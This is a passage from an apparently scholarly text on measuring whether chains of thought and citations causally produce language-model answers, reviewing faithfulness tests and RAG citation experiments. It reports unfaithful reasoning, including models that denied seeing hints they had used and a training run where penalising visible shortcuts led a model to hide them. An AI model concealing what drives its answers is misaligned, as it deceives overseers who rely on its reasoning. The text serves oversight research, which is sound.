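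Across six sets of questions and four models, this removed 46% of the steps on average. GPT-5's reasoning shrank from 9.8 steps to 3.8 on school arithmetic, and from 11.4 to 6.0 on a harder mathematics competition. The shortened reasoning gave the original answer in 86% of cases. The procedure only accepts deletions that preserve the answer, so the figure is presumably below 100% because the final test differed from the checks made during deletion. In a separate comparison that removed half the steps, this method preserved 79% of the answers, while random deletion preserved 47%.

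The model may still have used the deleted steps, because a minimal core need not be unique. The pump example has two, the manual and the bulletin, and the procedure would keep one and delete the other. If the two seemed equally harmless to remove, their order in the text would decide which one stayed. Chowdhury and Manocha present a core as a set of steps that is enough to preserve the answer, and they don't claim that it reveals the model's internal computation.

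They also report that the three most important steps accounted for 65% of the total leave-one-out effect. They point out that duplicated steps can each score close to zero on this measure. The total therefore omits redundant support, which could make support look more concentrated in a few steps than it is.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, avoid some of this by testing each step twice. They slightly change the numbers in a step, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The score is the average size of the two effects on the probability of the original answer:

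score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps changed|)

If a step repeats an earlier one, the first effect may be 0 and the second 1, so the score is one half instead of zero. The researchers found that the two effects often differed for the same step. However, the second test isn't quite a test of the step alone, because if the earlier step now gives 8 bar and the later one still gives 7, the model has to choose between them.

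Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replace a step and have a model regenerate everything after it. They drop the step if the new reasoning still reaches the answer. On school arithmetic, this cut the average number of steps from 8.1 to 2.0, while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. This test can remove a step even if nothing else in the original text repeats it, because the model may be able to reason its way to the answer by another route.

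### The cost of testing sets

Being sure of finding every redundant group requires testing every combination of sources, which means 2ⁿ combinations for n sources, or about a million for 20 passages. Exact Shapley values require the same number. Testing only pairs takes much less computation, with 190 pairs for 20 passages, but it misses any fact that appears three times.

Deleting sentences at random helps only if the context contains few copies of a fact. If there are five copies, each in its own sentence, and each sentence has an even chance of staying, one mask in 32 removes all five on average, so a ContextCite run with 32 masks would capture the effect of losing the fact about once. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) notes that documents retrieved for the same question tend to overlap, so the problem is likely to arise in the systems where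 people want attributions.

A researcher working with text can use its content to choose which sets to test. Yuan and colleagues detected copies automatically and masked them as a group, which achieved 78% of the additional effect of masking every annotated copy. Masking every region that contained the key words or numbers reduced answer survival at least as much, but it covered three times the area, so it removed more unrelated material. Chowdhury and Manocha's step-by-step deletion needs at most about T² checks for T reasoning steps, instead of 2ᵀ.

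Urbaniak and colleagues offer a way to apply the modified Halpern–Pearl definition that takes less computation. They call its central condition "witnessed necessity", which means that changing the candidate cause changes the outcome while certain other variables, the witnesses, stay at their actual values. Their example is a bank that checks men's credit and rejects all women without checking theirs. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. Changing only her gender wouldn't get her the loan, because the bank would then check her credit and reject her anyway. But if we hold fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check, changing her gender gets her the loan. Changing her credit score doesn't, whichever variables we hold fixed, so her gender was the cause. SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, tends to split the responsibility about evenly between gender and credit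 score.

An exact test has to search through all possible witnesses. In one experiment, it could not finish within an hour once there were 17 variables. Urbaniak and colleagues instead sample sets of candidates and witnesses and average the results. Their method ran with at least 73 variables, and with 89 it still identified causes correctly 85% of the time. However, it can miss a cause that only a rare witness reveals. It also requires a causal model in which one can set variables and simulate the outcome. A language model with accessible internals allows this in principle, but it has far more than 89 components, so a researcher would first have to narrow the search to a few passages and the heads that attend to them.

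### Following the information

Production accounts of causation instead require a process that connects the cause to the effect, and the effect need not depend on the cause. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, only her rock is a cause, because Billy's never touches the bottle. Both rocks are causes if they hit together. In the pump example, both documents would be causes if the number travelled from each of them to the answer, but only the manual would be a cause if the second head never copied anything. Urbaniak and colleagues point out that Alice's gender is also a cause on a production account, since the bank never used her credit score.

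Mueller considers a version in which causes pass on a conserved quantity, as one billiard ball passes momentum to another. He suggests that the running state of some older language models might play this role, but he doesn't identify a counterpart in transformers, the kind of model discussed here. Attention makes one hard to find, because the vector for "7" in the manual stays the same however many later tokens attend to it, whereas a billiard ball loses the momentum it gives away.

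A signal from the manual can also reach the final layers without affecting the answer, for example if a later component cancels it. To show that the model used the signal, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the answer changes, perhaps while holding the bulletin's contribution fixed. Production accounts fit our intuitions about the pump well, but they would lead to much the same experiments as the modified definition. Mueller likewise concludes that counterfactual theories remain the most useful for studying neural networks, because researchers can change any part of a network and observe the result.

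## Testing whether a chain of thought produced the answer

A chain of thought can be a redundant source too. A model that writes out a sum before answering may also be able to do the sum without writing anything, in which case the written version is only one of two ways to get the same number. Many researchers assume that the answer came from the written version. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 papers on chains of thought, and found that 217 of them relied on the written reasoning as an account of the model's computation. Researchers describe all the tests of that assumption as measures of faithfulness, but the tests change different things, so a chain can pass one and fail another.

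### Four edits to the reasoning

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) introduced four tests that researchers still use. Its example question is "5! equals what?" The model writes that 5! = 1×2×3×4×5, that this equals 120, and that the final answer is therefore 120.

| Test | What happens to the reasoning | Answer in the illustration | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
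| Early answering | The researcher cuts it off after the first line | 50 | Deletion of the later steps |
| Adding mistakes | The product becomes 100, and the model writes the rest again | 100 | Substitution |
| Paraphrasing | "1×2×3" becomes "1 times 2 times 3", and so on | 120 | Substitution of the wording only |
| Filler tokens | Rows of dots replace everything | 100 | Corruption |

If the answer changes when the chain of thought is cut short or a mistake is added to it, that is evidence that the answer depended on the reasoning. If paraphrasing the reasoning changes the answer, the model may be storing information in its choice of words that a human reader can't see. The filler test, which replaces the reasoning with dots, checks whether a chain of thought helps only because the extra tokens let the model do more computation without writing it out. If so, dots should raise accuracy as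 much as words do.

Lanham and colleagues ran the tests on a model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and 100 chains of thought per question. The chains were short, with four sentences on average. Dots didn't raise accuracy on any of the eight sets, and paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as the original. For the other two tests, they calculated roughly how often the answer differed from the original one, averaged over the places where they made the edit:

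| Questions | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic exam) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

Reasoning can affect answers without improving them. On LogiQA it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only a point, and on HellaSwag it lowered accuracy. Where the answer rarely changed, as on ARC Easy, Lanham and colleagues infer that the reasoning was mostly post hoc, written after the model had reached its conclusion. They add that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, since a model might work out an answer before writing any reasoning and then accurately describe how it did so.

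Mistakes also changed more answers than cuts did in all eight sets. The comparison isn't quite clean, because the model rewrote the remaining steps after a mistake but not after a cut. Still, it suggests that wrong reasoning can change an answer the model would have given with no reasoning.

### Needing the reasoning and following it

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, distinguish whether a model needs its reasoning from whether the reasoning constrains what the model does when it is wrong. All four combinations are possible, as these invented cases show:

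| | An error in the reasoning changes the answer | The answer survives the error |
|---|---|---|
| **The model needs the reasoning** | A long multiplication in which the model carries the error forward | A long multiplication in which the model spots the error and recalculates |
| **The model doesn't need it** | The model remembers a dose of 40 mg but defers to a written line that gives 60 mg | A simple sum that the model does without consulting what it wrote |

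Early answering detects whether the model needed the chain of thought to reach its answer, while inserting an error detects whether the chain constrained that answer. A researcher who runs only one of these tests and calls the result "faithfulness" has left the other property untested.

Jia and Mu tested for constraint. They took questions that the model Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly in at least three written steps, changed one step, cut everything after it and had the model continue. They didn't ask for the answer in a new turn, since the model might then have solved the question afresh. Sometimes the model ignored the error, sometimes it openly corrected it, and sometimes it followed the error to a wrong answer. The last outcome was more common where the model was less accurate to begin with:

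| Questions | Gemma's accuracy | Followed the error: Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles (BBH) | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

The DeepSeek model, which had learned to reason at length, followed far fewer errors. Gemma's rates also varied by subject within the exam questions, which all have the same format, from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

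Harder questions also came with different types of edits, so Jia and Mu added experiments to separate the effects of difficulty and edit type. Changing a number led Gemma to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school arithmetic and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. In a statistical analysis of all the results, they attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to edit type. But edit type can matter more than this suggests. On the harder arithmetic task, false claims in words misled the model 18.6% of the time, less than a third as often as changed numbers.

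The true gradient is probably less steep, for two reasons. First, when two people checked a random sample of the labels, they found that the model had followed the error in 24% of the puzzle cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for exam questions and none for school arithmetic, so the order stayed the same. Second, a model that fails 42% of the puzzles might also go wrong after a harmless interruption. Jia and Mu report that wrong continuations reused more words from the inserted error than continuations that ignored it, which supports their interpretation. Harmlessly rewording a step at the same place would be a stronger control.

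The choice between letting the model continue and stopping it also affects which steps seem to matter. In Jia and Mu's tests, an error a quarter of the way through the reasoning misled Gemma 33.5% of the time, and an error three quarters of the way through did so 22.5% of the time. Part of the reason is mechanical, since an early error leaves more steps in which the model can build on it. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted a step, removed everything after it and measured the model's confidence in the answer straight away. Their score is

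100 × (margin with intact reasoning − margin with corrupted reasoning) / |margin with intact reasoning|

The margin is the gap in logits between the right answer and the best wrong one, and the score is the percentage by which corruption reduces it. If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the score is 75, and if it rises from 4 to 6, the score is −50. The paper reports that the effect peaks 70 to 85% of the way through a chain, at a point called the "reasoning horizon", and then decays. But its table gives peaks from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16, where no later steps remain. The paper also defines the horizon as the step with the largest effect, so any later steps have smaller effects by definition.

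Ye and colleagues' more interesting result is an average score of −52.5 on a logic task that Gemma-2-9B answered with 99% accuracy. The negative score means the model was more confident in the right answer after they damaged and shortened its reasoning, which they interpret as post-hoc rationalisation. The result is good evidence that Gemma didn't need the complete chain, but weaker evidence about any single step because, as they acknowledge, the earlier steps might already have been enough.

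### When the model corrects the error

A model that continues from an inserted error may still get the right answer. Jia and Mu think the best case for an overseer is that the model states its correction openly, because the overseer can then read and check it. A correction the model doesn't mention is less helpful, because the written steps no longer lead to the answer.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, look for that mismatch. They had another model write plausible but flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, and placed it at the start of the reasoning of twelve open models. They counted only cases in which the inserted text favoured a different conclusion from the one the model had originally reached. A model passes if

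the original output is consistent, and the new output is consistent, and the new reasoning or answer reaches a different conclusion

An output is inconsistent if it changes sides without explaining why. The models failed in 49.7% of cases, mostly because the new output was inconsistent. In a typical failure, the reasoning accepts the flawed argument, but the model then gives its original answer. The pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, but 70% for legal questions, where a wrong conclusion is easier to defend. MiMo-7B's pass rate fell from 60% to 46% when developers added reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers and the right format.

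A model that writes "that step is wrong" and returns to its original answer also fails by this definition, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% therefore includes both open corrections, which a reader can follow, and hidden ones. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) goes further and treats unchanged answers in an audit of 30 chains as "reasoning theater", even though the model had often identified the contradiction.

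Readers can look for inconsistencies in a chain of thought without editing it. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought by signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. The experts, who agreed closely, labelled 23% of chains with right answers unfaithful, compared with 52% of those with wrong answers. Chains with wrong answers may really be unfaithful more often, but we would also expect this difference if poor reasoning looks unfaithful to readers. A skipped step doesn't show what the model would have answered had it written something else.

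### Changing the words or the activations

Inserting an error changes the model's input text, and the model may react to the change itself. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tried to avoid this by changing the model's internal activations instead of the words. They compared the results with those of ordinary text edits to the same steps.

Each of the researchers' questions links two to six made-up facts, such as "the r of X is Y", which the prompt lists among irrelevant ones. Because the names are invented, the model can't know the answers from training. It has to write down the name it reaches at each step. For every step, the researchers prepared a version of the prompt that leads to a different name and worked out in advance which final answer that name implies. In the text edit, they replaced the name in the written reasoning with the new one and had the model continue. In the activation patch,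 they kept the old name in the text and copied in the activations from the run where the model had written the new one. They counted a flip only if the model gave the predicted answer.

| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Flips to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Changing the name in the written step | 88.2% |
| Patching the step's activations at the eighth layer | 76.9% |
| Patching the original fact in the prompt | 83% |
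| Patching a random place that isn't a step | 11.3% |
| Patching after the model has answered | 0% |

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane compared the two interventions step by step and found 111 steps where only the text edit worked and 14 where only the patch did. The gap between the interventions was 20 percentage points for questions with two steps and about 7 for questions with six. They conclude that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, especially on easy questions, and that we should treat text-edit results as upper bounds.

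The patch may also understate that dependence. The model has to use the fact in the prompt, yet patching that fact produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so the method evidently misses some real dependence. A patch at the eighth layer comes too late to stop earlier layers from passing on information about the old name. The researchers also had to truncate the patch when the two names had different numbers of tokens. The true figure for Qwen3-4B could plausibly lie between the two measurements.

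The results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B are harder to dismiss. Its patch results fell from 68% with two steps to 30% with six, while its text-edit results stayed 9 to 19 points higher. It seems to have relied less on its written steps as the questions got longer, though the experiment covers only two small models from one family, on artificial questions. By contrast, Lanham and colleagues found that larger models depended less on their reasoning in most tasks. The kind of question may explain the difference. A larger model can answer more school science questions without writing out its reasoning, but neither Qwen model could have remembered facts about invented names.

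In the blackmail experiments described in the chapter on corruption, by contrast, handwritten edits understated the influence of the reasoning. To see how text edits can err in both directions, we can split their effect into two parts:

P(flip) = P(accepts the edit) × P(flip if it accepts) + P(rejects the edit) × P(flip if it rejects)

Suppose a model accepts an unfamiliar sentence in 10% of runs, and the sentence changes its decision in 90% of those. If the sentence never changes the decision when the model rejects it, the measured effect is 9%. The same thought in the model's own words might have changed the decision 90% of the time.

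In the lookup questions, the model will usually accept the edit, because it has no memory that contradicts the new name and its instructions tell it to work through the steps. But a model that had silently worked out the answer might also accept a written name that conflicted with its own result. The edit would then change the answer even though the original step hadn't produced it, as in the substitution chapter's example of a model that uses its memory unless the leaflet contradicts it. Because models accept edits more often in some tasks than in others, no fixed correction can turn the result of a text edit into a measure of what produced the original answer.

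### The hint test

The best-known evidence of unfaithful reasoning comes from a test that doesn't edit the reasoning at all. The researcher adds a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B, and selects the cases in which the model switches to B. The score is

cases in which the reasoning mentions the hint / cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer

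In an early version of this test, published in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the solved examples in a prompt so that the right option was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues recount that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers but never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues gave hints to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also describes reasoning models that denied seeing hints they had used.

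The counterfactual in this test is the same prompt without the hint. Comparing the answers to the two prompts shows that the hint affected the answer, and a reader then checks whether the reasoning discloses this. The test doesn't show whether the answer depended on the reasoning, because the reasoning is never changed independently of the prompt.

Barez and colleagues list four requirements for a faithful chain: its steps must be relevant to the answer, the answer must depend on them, the chain must include all the critical causes, and its reasoning must be sound. They concede that soundness isn't strictly necessary, since a model can faithfully report bad reasoning. The hint test mainly checks whether the chain omits a critical cause, while edits to the reasoning check relevance and dependence.

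A chain can pass those edits and still omit the reason for the answer. Barez and colleagues cite an example from Jack Lindsey and colleagues, in which a model had to multiply a cosine by five and got a hint that the result was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, so the result was 4. Lindsey and colleagues traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from 4 to 0.8. Changing the written 0.8 to 0.6 would probably change the answer to 3, which would show that the answer depends on that step but not that the step came from the hint. Jia and Mu likewise say that their experiments test the link from the reasoning to the answer, not the link from the model's computation to the reasoning.

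The rate of mentions can also change for reasons unrelated to how the model reaches its answers. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which developers accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone who counted only the mentions would have greatly overestimated the improvement. Training a model to mention hints might create the reverse problem, where the model makes more of the disclosures that the test rewards but explains nothing else any better.

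### Three tests of the same chains

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies two other tests to chains of thought that failed the hint test. The hints were a professor's opinion, a line of metadata containing the answer, and black squares marking an option. With three small models and three question sets, roughly 80% or more of the chains did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. Almost none mentioned the metadata or the squares.

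The filler test replaced the whole chain with a single "..." and left the hint in the prompt. The chain passed if the answer changed. Martin Tutek and colleagues developed the other test, which makes the model unlearn a reasoning step. They adjust the model's weights until it is much less likely to write that step, while trying to leave the rest of its behaviour intact. They then ask the question again without a chain of thought. The chain passes if the answer changes after the model unlearns any one of the steps. This test applies only when the model originally gave the same answer with and without the chain.

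These are some of the results with the professor hint. (StrategyQA consists of yes/no questions that require several facts, and OpenBookQA of school science questions.)

| Model and questions | Switched to the hinted answer | Didn't mention the hint | Of these, passed the filler test | Passed the unlearning test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, ARC Easy | 1,427 | 1,181 | 531 of 1,181 | 239 of 711 |
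| Gemma-3-4B, StrategyQA | 102 | 83 | 0 of 83 | 0 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC Easy | 161 | 158 | 61 of 158 | 54 of 83 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, StrategyQA | 72 | 68 | 12 of 68 | 47 of 56 |
| Qwen3-32B, OpenBookQA | 84 | 55 | 31 of 55 | not tested |
| Llama-3.3-70B, OpenBookQA | 174 | 120 | 15 of 120 | not tested |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a missing mention doesn't prove a chain unfaithful. The table supports this, but the results vary widely between models. Gemma's chains on StrategyQA failed every test, while most of the Llama-3.2-3B chains on the same questions passed the unlearning test.

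The filler and unlearning tests also pass chains for nearly opposite reasons. A chain passes the filler test if removing it changes the model's answer, and the unlearning test excludes such chains. With Llama-3.2-3B on StrategyQA, 12 of the 68 chains passed the filler test and 56 were eligible for unlearning. For those 56, the model would have given the same answer without the written text, but the knowledge in the text seems to have supported that answer. Calling both groups faithful is reasonable if faithfulness means agreement with the model's computation, but only the filler test shows that the model relied on the chain as part of its context.

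Longer chains also pass the unlearning test more easily, because a chain passes if unlearning any one of its steps changes the answer. The rule for setting the unlearning strength allowed up to 5% of the answers to other questions to change. If each step had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer by accident, a six-step chain would pass 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%, of the time. That couldn't explain 47 passes out of 56, but it could account for a good part of the lower results.

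Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for the same kind of agreement without retraining the model. They identified internal features that were active both when a model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning, then removed these features from the direct run. The answer's probability fell much more than when they removed random features. The number of shared features only weakly predicted the size of this effect, since an above-median overlap made an above-median effect only about 8% more likely in relative terms. Some important shared features never appeared in the written reasoning, which again shows that what a chain mentions can differ from what supports the answer.

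### Is a missing mention just an omission?

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains omit the hint only because a short text can't include every influence on an answer. To test this, they generated 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains would mention the hint. If n chains led to the hinted answer and c of those mentioned the hint, the estimate is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

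where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains from n. With the professor hint, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. With the metadata and the black squares, extra samples made little difference to the small models. Qwen3-32B improved with all three hints, though most with the professor.

They take the rise as evidence of omission, because they argue that a model that was only occasionally faithful wouldn't show such a steady increase, or such different curves for different hints. But the estimate can never fall as k grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in one run out of ten would reach about 1 − 0.9¹⁶ = 0.81 at k = 16, and one that mentioned it in one run out of a thousand would stay below 0.02. Random mentions at different rates would therefore produce both the rising curves and the flat ones. The results show that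 these models can mention a professor's opinion and hardly ever mention black squares. The value at k = 1 is still the relevant one for an overseer who has only one chain to read.

The automatic judge that looked for mentions of the hint's influence was also unreliable. Its reported error rates imply that, in a sample of 100 chains labelled by people, it found 5 of the 16 that acknowledged this influence and wrongly flagged 9 others. It was right 80 times, but always answering "no mention" would have been right 84 times. Because it flagged 14 chains in total, close to the correct 16, the overall rate of mentions is still roughly right, but the judge often picked the wrong chains. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the filler and unlearning tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, and the results barely changed.

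Their strongest evidence comes from separating the hint's direct and indirect effects, as defined in the second chapter. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint and pasted in reasoning the model had written when the hint was present, using only chains of thought that didn't mention it. With the professor hint, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger for the black squares. In Qwen3-32B, reasoning written with the metadata hint present made the hinted answer *less* likely, so the two effects can work against each other in practice.

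An indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped determine the answer. The two groups of researchers disagree about whether this makes the reasoning faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but regard any notable amount of it as dangerous. Zaman and Srivastava's own examples help to explain why. To justify a hinted answer, one model reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed. In another case, the reasoning left out glaciers and grasslands, which it had discussed without the hint. A reader could find the bad step in the first example and might notice the omission in the second, but could not tell from either text that a hint had caused it.

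## Testing whether retrieved evidence produced the answer

A citation looks easier to check than a chain of thought, because the reader can open the document and look for the statement. That check shows whether the document supports the statement, but not whether the document had anything to do with the model's answer. If a model writes "the maximum dose is 40 mg" and cites the leaflet, a reader could take the citation to mean three things:

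| Possible meaning | How to test it | Verdict for the 40 mg leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Support: the leaflet backs up the statement | Read the leaflet | True |
| Dependence: the model would not have made the statement without the leaflet | Delete the leaflet | Mostly false (0.96 with it, 0.90 without) |
| Origin: the model took the dose from the leaflet | Change the dose in the leaflet, or trace the number inside the model | Unclear |

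Testing whether evidence supports an answer requires neither a counterfactual nor access to the model. Testing whether the answer depended on the evidence, or came from it, does require a counterfactual, and one can be true without the other. A model may copy a drug's dose from a leaflet even though it could have produced the same dose from its training. A page that mentions only the drug's name might also prompt the model to produce a dose learned in training. Deleting that page would then remove the answer, even though the dose didn't come from the page.

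*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026), a survey, credits retrieval with a correct answer only if the model couldn't have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. These tests of dependence suit a developer who wants to know what a search tool adds, but under them the leaflet gets no credit even if the model copied the dose from it.

### Moving a citation

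Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also causally affected it. Their main concern is post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite, perhaps just by matching words. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin, after retrieving one document that states this and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. If the model answered from memory, citing the second document is neither correct nor faithful. Citing the first is correct but still unfaithful, and a reader can't tell this from the answer and citation alone.

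They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model receives a question and five retrieved documents, and writes an answer with citations.
2. The researchers take a short phrase that has a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
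4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

The bare phrase doesn't support any claim, so a model that cites documents for their meaning should ignore it. Command R+ cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

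Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the figure is the share of planted phrases that attracted a citation, not the share of ordinary citations that were wrong. The experiment also tests where the citation points, not where the answer came from. Command R+ could have taken the answer from the right document both times and then chosen its citation by matching words. That would be a bad way to cite, but it wouldn't be post-rationalisation as they define it. They acknowledge that the test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model produces its answer.

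They propose a second test of a faithful citation. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get it from elsewhere, such as its memory. Because the answer can stay the same when a citation passes this test, the answer alone can't show that a citation failed.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control:

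effect of planting = P(cites the document | words planted) − P(cites the document | no words planted)

In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

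Planting four words in an uncited document moved the citation in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of cases on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and in 2.9% on a set based on web pages. The control mattered most for documents that the model had already cited for another sentence. After the planting, the model still cited 79% to 90% of these somewhere in its answer, but it had cited all of them before, so this range does not measure the effect of planting. Counting only citations for the planted claim gave an effect of 11 to 20 percentage points.

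Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions. I conclude only that four words can move about that many citations. The article may well have been the real source of the first answer, even though the cartoon is a bad source for the second. Khan and Bhuyan also mention that the model might have been following its instructions to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contained the claim's words.

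They also tested three search agents that other developers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was detectably better than the original model, and one was slightly worse on the web questions. This is not very surprising, because the training did not penalize the agents for citing the wrong passage.

To find out what makes a model cite, van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", either with a document that gives the answer or with an irrelevant document of the same form. They measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which starts a citation, to a full stop. The score for a patch is the share of the gap between the two runs that it closes:

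score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

If the preference is 2 with the relevant document, −3 with the irrelevant one and −1 after a patch, the score is 0.4.

Patching the internal values at the word "Uganda" in the question could restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The model seems to mark the word as one that also appears in the document. The values at the answer itself were not among the most important. Scaling the components involved in citing up by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

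This is good evidence that citing and answering can be partly separate processes. It is weaker evidence that the model cites only because the names match, since the relevant document both mentions Uganda and gives its capital. A document about Uganda's coffee exports would help separate the two explanations.

### Changing the evidence

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) use substitution to test whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or the model's memory. They find a value, usually a year, that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false value throughout the passages, and ask the question again. They attribute the answer to the passages if the model gives the false value, and to memory if it repeats the original. They set aside most other outcomes.

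| Model | Answers attributed to memory |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% |

An earlier version of the test left the original value in the passages' titles, and correcting this roughly halved the rates. The models tested were small ones from 2024, and it is unclear how far the figures apply to current commercial systems.

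The models also cited sources when they answered from memory. The four larger models gave citations for 89% to 100% of these answers, about the same as for answers from the passages. These citations were all wrong, because no passage still contained the original value.

The rates also depended on how far the researchers moved the year:

| Change in the year | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
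| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

This is a problem if the rates are meant to show where the original answers came from. The model gave those answers before anyone changed a year, so their origin can't depend on the size of the change. Some models, like the imaginary ones in the chapter on substitution, may reject an implausible year even though they would have copied a plausible one. Others may answer from memory until the passage contradicts it. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than any of these figures.

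In about a quarter of its cases, Qwen2.5-14B's answer drew on two sources. It included both the false year from the passage and the year learned in training, with a note that the passage seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues attribute such answers to the passages. Three people judged a sample of 120 answers, and their majority verdict differed from the automatic label on 20, of which 15 were answers of this kind.

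Abbas and colleagues also tried to detect answers from memory with a standard program that checks whether a passage supports a statement, but it did no better than chance. They attribute this to models citing passages that agree with their remembered answers, which is a good explanation for ordinary passages, where remembered and retrieved answers may both have support. But here the program read the altered passages, none of which contained the remembered year, so a competent checker should have noticed the mismatch. On Qwen2.5-7B, it instead rated the remembered answers as better supported on average, which mainly suggests that it was bad at spotting wrong years.

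Ten methods were compared by the chance that each would rate a random answer from memory as more likely to come from memory than a random answer from the passages. Random guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out deletion scored 0.54 to 0.67. The best approach compared the model's probabilities for the disputed value with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. However, the useful information came from the probabilities without the passages, so this approach mostly detects what the model had stored in memory rather than which source it used.

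Even 0.79 is too low for flagging individual citations. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers come from memory, and a detector catches 70% of them but also flags 25% of the rest. It flags 56 answers from memory and 230 others, so only about one flag in five is right.

Models can also name a legal authority without depending on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, kept the facts of a case fixed and changed the legal authority. For example, they asked whether the facts violated Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture, instead of Article 8, on private life. When told to name the authority they relied on, the models named the right one in 67% to 100% of outputs. In the human rights and US Supreme Court tasks, the verdict changed in 30% to 77% of cases. Some of these changes may be noise, because merely rewording the question changed 14% to 23%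 of verdicts on one pair of articles.

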